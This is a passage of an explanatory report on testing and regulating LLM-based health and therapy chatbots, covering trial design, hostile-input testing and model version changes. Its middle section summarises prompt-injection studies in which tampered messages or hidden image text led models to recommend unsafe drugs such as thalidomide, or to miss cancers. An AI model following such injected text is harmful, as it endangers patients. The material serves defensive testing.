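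The requirement should probably depend on what the LLM does and what the developer claims. If the LLM only sorts messages and people still write every reply, a good test of the sorting may be enough. If it runs the sessions, the developer needs a trial with patients, though not necessarily a non-inferiority trial. A trial against a credible control would show directly whether the product works. Such a trial would need about 95 people per group if the true effect is 0.41, or 220 if it is no larger than the pooled effect for scripts. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* also recommends larger randomised trials, ideally with active comparators, before anyone claims these tools have a clinical benefit.

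A developer who takes this route can no longer cite the old trial as evidence that the new product works, but doesn't need to. A developer who still wants to rely on the old trial should compare three groups for at least six weeks: one using the LLM version, one using the script, and one using a control such as a self-help book. Comparing the LLM version with the script is informative only if the script beats the control.

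Whichever design the developer chooses, they should compare each new release with the version that the original trial tested. If each release is instead compared with the previous one and only has to keep half its benefit, as little as an eighth of the original benefit could remain after three releases.

### Count the people who got worse

A trial large enough to measure average benefit may still be too small to compare harm. Suppose 5% of people who use the script get clearly worse, for example by five points or more on the PHQ-9. To rule out an increase to 7.5% with the LLM version, the developer would need about 1,200 people per group, even if the two versions were equally safe. For rarer harms, the trial can only set an upper limit on the rate, which is about 0.34% if none of 890 people has a serious event.

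The developer should report how many people got worse in each group, as well as the averages, and try to find out what happened to those who dropped out. People who stop using a therapy app because it upset them are unlikely to fill in its final questionnaire. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, which reported no adverse events, more than 50 of the 147 participants didn't complete the last survey.

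The trial should also have the same level of supervision as the product will have once it is on sale. If staff read conversations during the trial, the developer should publish how often they stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't. For Therabot, that would mean reviewing each of the 28 interventions and corrections to judge whether software alone would have caught the problem.

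## Test what happens when the input is hostile or false

A user could not have talked the 2017 version of Woebot into recommending a three-day fast, because the software could send only lines that people had written in advance.

An LLM receives the developer's instructions and the patient's message together as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, defines prompt injection as an attack in which the model treats input as "instructions rather than data". If the attack works, the model follows the attacker's text instead of the developer's instructions.

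A trial of a scripted product could not have recorded this hazard, however carefully the researchers counted adverse events, because the script had no instructions that a message could override. A developer can't cite the absence of such events as evidence about the LLM version. (An intruder could break into the company's database and rewrite the script, but that is an ordinary security breach, and the LLM version is exposed to it too.)

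Hostile or false text can come from patients trying to get around the product's rules, or from a third party who tampers with a message or writes something that reaches the model through a document or web page. Honest patients may also be wrong. The old trials probably included honest mistakes, so their results reflect how the script handled them. But an LLM, unlike a script, can elaborate on a mistake.

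### When someone tampers with a patient's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated a third party who alters a patient's message on its way to the model. A malicious browser extension could do this without the patient noticing.

The team wrote 12 six-turn conversations in which a patient describes a problem, asks for treatment and later asks whether it is safe. They ran each one three times on three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), with and without tampering. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment the attacker wanted, such as the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache.

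The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without tampering, the models made an unsafe recommendation in four of 108. The attacks' success rate fell only slightly as the potential harm, as judged by clinicians, increased: it was 100% for moderate harm, 93.3% for high harm and 91.7% for extremely high harm. (The counts behind the last two figures don't match the paper's list of scenarios, but both rates are above 90% however the scenarios are grouped.)

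All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku. It refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. The other two models recommended it every time.

In 75 of the 108 conversations, the bad advice was still there two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. A patient who checks the advice with the same chatbot may therefore get no correction.

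Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide attack on three flagship models of the time. It succeeded in all five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without tampering, none of the three recommended the drug. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, so the test can't rank the models. But it does show that paying for a more capable model was not enough to prevent the attack in October 2025.

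### Instructions hidden in images

If a chatbot accepts photographs or scanned letters, an attacker can also put instructions in them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), using images of 18 confirmed cancers, including liver scans and photographs of melanomas. They added instructions to report that nothing was wrong, some of which a person looking at the image could easily overlook. In 594 attacks on four models, the share of cancers that each model missed rose sharply.

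| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, these models missed too many cancers to be reliable, and all four are now old. The attempts to protect them are more relevant to current products. The researchers told each model to behave ethically, had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and tried both together. None of these defenses worked for three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

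Developers often list "a second model checks every reply" as a control in the hazard log. If the second model receives the same hostile input, it may fail too, so the developer needs to show that the check works on such input.

Newer models have improved somewhat. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 surgical video clips. Under a text attack, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 26%. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes warned that text in the video looked inconsistent, but its accuracy still fell from 80% to 45%.

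A defence that helps one model may make another worse. In a smaller test on clips of bleeding, asking the models to reason step by step raised one model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% and lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

### Outside text that nobody wrote as an attack

Ordinary advertising can also change what a model recommends. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that Mount Sinai researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. When a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug came before the case, the models chose that drug in 47.6% of responses, compared with 35% when they saw the case alone. In four cases, they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

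The advertisements didn't clearly increase unsafe choices, and the models often switched from one suitable treatment to another. That is reassuring for a general chatbot but less so for one that claims to follow a tested protocol. If the protocol names a first-choice drug and the chatbot recommends a different one because of an advertisement, the patient isn't getting the treatment the trial tested.

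A tester has to run the same case with and without the outside text and compare the results, because reading transcripts probably won't reveal the problem. In a sample of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, and the recommendations usually looked reasonable.

Sometimes the text is accurate but belongs to another patient. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a 2026 paper on supervising clinical LLMs with fixed rules, cites a test in which six models made 1.2 million calls to electronic health records. The models frequently failed to notice that the patient's identity didn't match. Developers shouldn't leave this check to an LLM, because ordinary software can compare two patient numbers exactly.

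### Honest users who are wrong

Patients misremember drug names, misunderstand test results and repeat things they read online. To test how models handle such errors, Omar, Sorin, Collins and their co-authors wrote 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a disease or laboratory test that doesn't exist. They gave the cases to six LLMs and counted how often each model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

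The rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. Changing the temperature didn't significantly help. Adding a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a researcher as saying that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third.

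The warning takes almost no work to add, so a developer should probably try it. But it could also make a chatbot challenge patients who are right, and a chemotherapy patient who reports a fever shouldn't have to prove it. The developer should test the warning on true statements as well as false ones.

Newer models may still have this problem. The software vendor Respan reports that in a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 elaborated on invented details in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. This report is second-hand, but a developer can easily run the same kind of test on its own product.

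A larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 tested whether models accept false medical claims, and whether the style of the text matters. Doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. In one note, patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus were to drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and invented cases. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. (Dennstädt gives the size of the study as 20 models and 3.4 million queries, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts.)

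GPT-4o did best of the usable models, accepting 10.6% of false claims overall. Its rate was 53% in the earlier study, but here the researchers had asked the models to look for false information. A patient who uploads a discharge letter and asks what to do next doesn't ask the chatbot to check it for mistakes. Some models with extra medical training did worse than GPT-4o, so the words "medically trained" on a product's website are not evidence that it will reject false claims.

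The models were also more likely to accept a false claim if the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. Patients often say similar things, such as telling an insulin app "my doctor said I could double it". The doctor may have said so, or the patient may have misheard. An LLM can't find out which, but software can block the dose change until the clinician enters the new plan.

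### Patients who push against the rules

Some patients want something the protocol withholds. A person with an eating disorder may want a calorie limit, and someone dependent on opioids may want advice that supports another prescription. They don't need technical skill, or even an intention to deceive, to sway the model. In Wasenmüller and colleagues' simulated therapy sessions, a patient's dislike of the exercises was often enough to make the model skip them.

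*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of how readily models obey unsafe instructions. Researchers gave 601 cases with safe and potentially harmful options to 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models chose a harmful option 16.6% of the time. With a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else, the rate fell to 10.1%. The reminder lowered the rate for 19 of the 20 models, but 10.1% is still far too high for a product that treats patients.

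The researchers also ran identical cases ten times. In 80.4% of these groups of ten runs, all the answers fell into the same category. Some of the other groups contained both safe and harmful answers, so a tester who tries each case once could easily record a safe answer when the next patient would get a harmful one.

### Whether attacks on general models matter for a guarded product

Most of these studies tested general models with no product around them. A finished chatbot may have checks like Woebot's, which kept off-topic messages and commands away from the model. If the chatbot never reads web pages or accepts images, some of the attacks can't reach it.

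This is a good reason not to copy the 94.4% into a hazard log as the probability of harm. The risk to a patient is roughly

P(attack) × P(success | attack) × P(the patient acts on the advice)

and Lee and colleagues measured only the middle term, for models without a product's guardrails. The first term is probably small. But even a small probability can matter in a popular product. If one in 10,000 of Woebot's 1.5 million users had met a tampered message, and 90% of the attacks had worked, 135 people would have received dangerous advice. The rate of one in 10,000 is made up, and a developer has no obvious way to estimate the real one, because it could change overnight if someone published an attack.

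The objection is much weaker as a reason not to test. Guardrails may stop these attacks, but the developer has to show that they do, and there is reason to doubt it because most of the safeguards that Clusmann and colleagues tried failed. Finished products can also fail without an attacker. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports on the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that had launched a month earlier. The researchers found that it might not send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, and they had serious concerns about its safeguards for people in a suicidal crisis. Their study doesn't measure resistance to injection, but it shows that a company can release a finished health product with important safety gaps.

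Even if few patients would attack their own care, hostile or false input can also come from third parties and from patients who are mistaken. Honest mistakes are probably the most common of these three problems and should take up much of the testing.

### How the design limits the worst outcome

Guardrails make a successful attack less likely. A deterministic core, which always makes the same clinical decision for the same recorded inputs, also limits what a successful attack can do.

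Suppose that an attacker completely controls what the software records. At any step s of a flowchart, the attacker can then choose the recorded answer r but can't change the fixed table f, so the worst clinical decision has a harm of

max over r of H(f(s, r))

where H is the harm that a decision would do to this patient. A tester can find it without attacking anything, by going through the table and asking what would happen if each recorded answer were false. If the protocol exists only in a prompt, the maximum is over every reply that the model could write, and nobody can list those.

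Suppose a patient using an insulin app is on 20 units a day. The clinician has set a maximum of 40 units, and the software allows increases of no more than 20%, at least three days apart. If an attack makes every reading look high, the dose rises to 24 units, then to about 29 and 35, and reaches the 40-unit maximum no sooner than nine days after the first increase. Twice the right dose of insulin could still kill someone, so these limits don't make the app safe. But they give the patient or clinician time to notice, and a symptom lock like UpDoc's may stop the increases if the attack doesn't also keep the symptoms out of the record. If the protocol were only in a prompt, the model could recommend 200 units in its first reply.

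The limit holds only if the LLM can't alter the clinician's plan and the app shows the dose in fixed text.

A core gives less protection in triage, where one wrong decision may be enough to harm the patient. In the earlier example of the chemotherapy patient with a fever, the worst result depends on how much of the product the LLM controls.

| What the LLM does | What hostile or false text can change | Worst message the patient could get |
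|---|---|---|
| Interprets messages; people write the replies | The recorded answer | Approved advice for someone without a fever |
| Words each step of a flowchart | The recorded answer and the wording | The right step, in words that tell her not to bother |
| Answers questions beside a scripted core | The answers in the question box | Advice to ignore what the core told her |
| Runs the session from a prompt | Everything in the conversation | Anything the model can write, such as a dangerous dose of heparin |

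Even in the first row, she could stay at home with an infection that kills her. The developer can reduce that risk by rewriting the table so that, for example, anyone who mentions shivering has to enter their temperature twice. Every reply could also end with the hospital's phone number in fixed text. These changes help against honest mistakes and misheard answers as well as attacks.

In the first row, the worst a CBT chatbot can do is give an approved line at the wrong moment, as Tessa did when it praised the user who typed "Don't eat", whereas a prompted chatbot could go on to write that user a diet.

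A deterministic core doesn't protect private information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that a poorly secured LLM with access to confidential records could reveal them. The simplest protection is to give the model only the current patient's data, so that it has no other patients' records to reveal.

### How to run the tests

The developer should test the finished product, with its filters and fixed text in place, through every route that text can take to the model, including the chat box, uploaded letters, photographs and the hospital's own educational materials. People with security experience should design the hostile cases, and clinicians, who know which mistakes patients make, should write the false statements.

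Each case needs a matching one without the hostile or false text, so that the tester can tell what the text changed. The tester should continue each conversation for several turns after the attack and repeat the whole conversation, ideally at least ten times.

The results should separate errors by how much harm they could do. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) makes this point about LLMs in orthodontics, where an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol each count as one hallucination but would lead a clinician to act very differently. A chatbot that explains a non-existent vitamin deficiency 20 times may be less dangerous than one that recommends thalidomide once.

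If 1,000 attacks all fail, the developer can claim only that the product resisted those particular attacks. When none of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations goes wrong, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. The rule doesn't work for attacks, because a real attacker doesn't pick at random from the tester's list. An attacker can keep trying until something works and then use it on every patient who has the same product. The safety case should therefore still state the worst that could happen if another attack succeeded.

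## Decide what happens when the underlying model changes

A developer who has tested an LLM product for fidelity, benefit and resistance to attack has evidence about only the model version they tested. That model usually belongs to another company, which decides when to update or withdraw it. Scripts don't have this problem, so the 2017 Woebot decision tree would still send the same lines today if someone had kept a working copy.

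### The model in the Woebot trial was already due for withdrawal

Woebot Health's trial comparing a script with an LLM mostly used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, running on Microsoft's Azure service. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 6 July 2023. The trial appeared on a public registry 11 days later, and the first participant joined in October. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 4 January 2024 as the model's shutdown date on OpenAI's own service, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 14 June 2024 for Azure. The trial's results came out in May 2025, 11 months after the Azure shutdown.

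OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* called the successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a "drop-in replacement". OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down in September 2026 and suggested two replacements. One of them, gpt-5-mini, shuts down on 11 December 2026. A developer who followed this advice and chose gpt-5-mini would now be moving to a fourth model but would have trial data only for the first.

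OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which many studies in earlier sections used. Versions given extra training shut down on the same day as the original model, so the catheter chatbot in Seoul would need a new model too.

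The first version of GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and is due to be shut down after 16 months. If a developer had started a year-long trial of a product built on it the day it was released, they would have had about four months to use the results before the shutdown.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

Some of the largest measured changes between model versions come from a task far from medicine, judging research papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave different versions of a model the same papers and the same prompt. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Two Gemini versions accepted 92% and 29%. Rewriting the instructions or changing the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points. The Opus test used only about two dozen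 papers, but in the setup with the widest gap, the newer version gave a lower verdict than the older one on 19 of them and a higher verdict on none.

This matters for health products because some developers use an LLM to score transcripts for fidelity. If the supplier updates that LLM, the scores could rise or fall sharply even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared three chatbots' answers to 12 cases between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answer changed in seven cases, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and some were further away. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently on the same day, so updates may not explain all of these changes.

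Other studies found more stability. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 600 questions from China's medical licensing exam and found that performance held steady. *AI in respiratory care* found no day-to-day trend in six models over a week.

A similar total score can hide changes that matter to patients. If an old version interprets 940 of 1,000 test messages correctly and a new one interprets 950, the new version may have fixed 40 errors and introduced 30 others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied LLMs that judge search results, calls these new errors regressions and found them much more common with some prompts than with others. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to predict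 which items a new version will get wrong and found none that works for every model. The developer therefore has to rerun the whole test.

Even a change in output format can break a product. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data and that some versions added explanations when the prompt asked only for code. If a health product's software is built to receive only "fever: yes" from the LLM, it may fail to read the same answer inside a sentence, and then the fever protocol won't start.

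### A fixed version may not stay fixed

Suppliers often offer a model under a general name and can switch that name to a newer version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

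Developers can avoid this by pinning the model, which means requesting a version by its dated name. Pinning probably works most of the time, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that results from a dated version of GPT-4o changed between May and June 2026. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers think an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could also produce exactly zero every time.

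One unexplained case is a reason to check pinned models, though not to give up on pinning. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes rerunning a performance test every night, a simple method that the consultancy proposed to the FDA in 2024.

### What a predetermined change control plan can cover

In the US, a company can ask the FDA to authorise future changes through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), as UpDoc did. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the company uses the plan to describe the changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The normal rules for changed devices apply to any change outside the plan.

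For dosing logic, the pass condition can be exact. If f is the old code and g is the new code, the update passes when

g(x) = f(x)

for every set of readings x in the test. A single different dose is a failure, and nobody has to judge whether it matters.

Free text would fail this kind of test even if nothing had changed, because the same model can word the same reply in many ways. The developer of a CBT chatbot therefore has to set a limit on how often the new version may fail. The number of sessions to rate with each version is roughly

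n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / M²

where p is the share of sessions that go wrong with the old version and M is the increase the developer wants to rule out. If 5% of sessions miss a step and the developer wants to rule out an increase of two percentage points, clinicians have to rate about 1,860 sessions with each version. Ruling out an increase of five points takes about 300, but it could let the share of faulty sessions almost double.

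Some of an LLM's tasks have a right answer. If a patient says "118", the software should record 118, so a plan can require an exact match for the recorded number while allowing the wording of the reply to vary.

It is less clear whether a plan can cover a new foundation model, because the company has to describe the change in advance and the next model may not exist yet. After the FDA's November 2025 hearing, Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) listed unresolved questions, including how specific a plan for generative AI can be and what limits should apply to automatic updates. A company could perhaps describe the test instead of the model, and promise to adopt only a version that passes. That seems reasonable for an LLM that sorts messages into fixed categories, because the test covers most of what it does. It is much harder to justify for an LLM that runs therapy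 sessions, because passing a fidelity test is only weak evidence that patients will get better.

### What the FDA is considering

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks for advice on these problems without settling them. According to Arnold & Porter, the paper covers changes by the device company, changes from the model's continuing evolution, and updates by an outside model supplier. The agency's options range from having the company document a change in its own quality records to requiring FDA authorisation before the change.

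The paper suggests using the tests from before sale as a baseline, which the company would repeat after a change. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering repeating tests periodically against preset limits, having clinicians review real inputs and outputs, and monitoring for gradual decline. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA recognises that those systems would also need evaluation.

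Repeating a benchmark won't be enough by itself. The FDA has said that static tests aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). A chatbot could pass the same 1,000 test messages every month while patients start using slang that none of the messages contain.

The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help companies detect when outside suppliers update their models. It also proposes voluntary master files, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, including its commitments on updates. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A small therapy company is also unlikely to get many commitments from a supplier the size of OpenAI or Google, so it should rely mainly on its own tests.

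Lenz points out that existing quality rules require a company to verify its device again when it changes the design, but a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change. A company could therefore follow the rules and never retest a product that had become worse.

### The dispute over products that keep changing

At the November 2025 hearing, panel member Goodman asked how often a continuously changing system should be revalidated. The FDA summary doesn't record anyone proposing an interval. Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health replied that independent bodies should share the monitoring with manufacturers. Zuckerman thought evaluating such systems was "nearly impossible", especially with the FDA's limited resources. Abrams wanted drift dealt with before authorisation because he thought the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later.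 Jacobson preferred continuous testing by developers.

Zuckerman's objection is strong when a product automatically moves to the supplier's latest model, because patients may be using a new version before a trial of the old one ends. But if the developer pins the model, each version of the product stays fixed and people can test it separately. Her concern about the FDA's resources is harder to answer, because someone still has to check each version. Two speakers from MIT, Celi and Hilel, suggested requiring companies to provide an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could run tests, such as simulated crises. This would spread the work and reduce reliance on the developer's own account.

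Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, which may make Abrams's demand seem impossible, but a company can still learn something useful about drift before sale. It can run the finished product on several existing versions of the model and report how much the results differ. It can also damage the product deliberately, for example by deleting a safety rule from the prompt, to see whether its monitoring detects the fault. Monitoring that misses a planted fault will probably miss one that a supplier introduces. These tests don't predict what the next model will do, so Jacobson is right that testing has to continue after sale.

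### A procedure for changing models

The developer should start by listing every model the product calls, including those in the guardrails and any LLM that scores transcripts, and pin each one to a dated version. The safety case should name those versions. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" in mental health research covers several versions that behave differently. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree in *Authors’ Reply*, but add that treatments grouped together in reviews are rarely identical.

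Next, the developer needs a fixed set of test cases to run on every version. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set each time, which also helps to show whether the developer has merely adjusted the prompt until the familiar cases pass. For outcomes such as "send the helpline numbers", the paper measures drift as

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

which is the share of messages x that lead to a different outcome after the update. The developer should first run the old version twice to see how often it disagrees with itself. In a 2023 comparison of GPT versions, that happened in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. If the old version disagrees with itself on 3% of messages and with the new version on 4%, the update has probably changed little. If the second figure is 15%, clinicians should look at every changed outcome. D doesn't detect a worse reply of the same type, so clinicians also have to rate the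 text.

Before the provider retires the old model, the developer should run it on a large set of simulated patients, have clinicians rate the results, and keep the transcripts. Once the model is retired, nobody can generate new conversations with the version that patients used in the trial.

No regulator has set rules for which changes need which tests, but the following would be a sensible starting point.

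| What changes | What to do before release |
|---|---|
| The model behind an LLM that only sorts messages or records facts | Rerun the fixed and fresh test sets; check every changed outcome that could cause serious harm |
| The model behind an LLM that words replies | The same tests, plus clinicians' ratings of the wording and the tests with hostile and false input |
| The model behind an LLM that runs sessions | All of the above, plus a full fidelity test in which raters don't know which version they are reading |
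| The LLM takes on a larger role, or starts using a new treatment method | A new trial with patients |
| Fidelity or safety falls outside the agreed limits | Keep the old version, or fix the new one and retest; run a new trial if the developer still wants to release it |

A new trial for every version would be safer in principle, but few companies could finish one before the next model arrived. The version on sale will therefore inevitably differ somewhat from the version in the trial. The tests in the table provide bridging evidence, which helps show whether the trial results still apply to the newer version.

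After release, clinicians should read a random sample of real conversations as well as those the software flags. If they read 200 a month and a new fault affects 2% of conversations, they have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once in the first month. If the fault affects one conversation in 1,000, the chance is only 18%, so the developer also needs to give patients and clinicians an easy way to report harm. The FDA's advisory committee also wanted companies to track how much people use the product. A sudden fall in use after an update could mean patients are getting less treatment.

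Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues for concentrating monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. By that standard, an LLM that runs therapy sessions needs much more monitoring than one that chooses between a lesson on sleep and a lesson on worry.

### The cost of staying on an old model

Pinning preserves the model's faults along with the evidence. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a 2026 review, found that newer models generally did better. For example, GPT-4's sleep advice for athletes scored 0.67 for content validity, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5. If a supplier makes its new model better at recognising suicidal messages or resisting prompt injection, patients using the old one don't benefit. A model that never changes also gives attackers more time to find a method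 that works.

Newer models aren't always safer. Respan reported that GPT-5 elaborated on invented medical details more often than GPT-4o, which is a good reason not to update automatically. A developer also can't assume that going back to the old model will undo the damage from a bad update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that reverting after a successful upgrade can lose more than the upgrade did.

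A developer can avoid depending on the supplier's timetable by running an open-weight model on its own computers. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests this as a way to control changes. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Both options let a developer postpone switching models, but patients could then stay on an outdated model for years.

Pinning is therefore most useful for gaining time to test. The developer should test each new version soon after its release and switch when it is safer than the old one and follows the protocol at least as well. Waiting until the old model is about to be retired leaves little time to fix problems.

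The developer also needs a plan in case the supplier withdraws the model at short notice for safety reasons, since some patients may be halfway through treatment. If the developer has kept the scripted version running, patients can continue with that while clinicians test a replacement.
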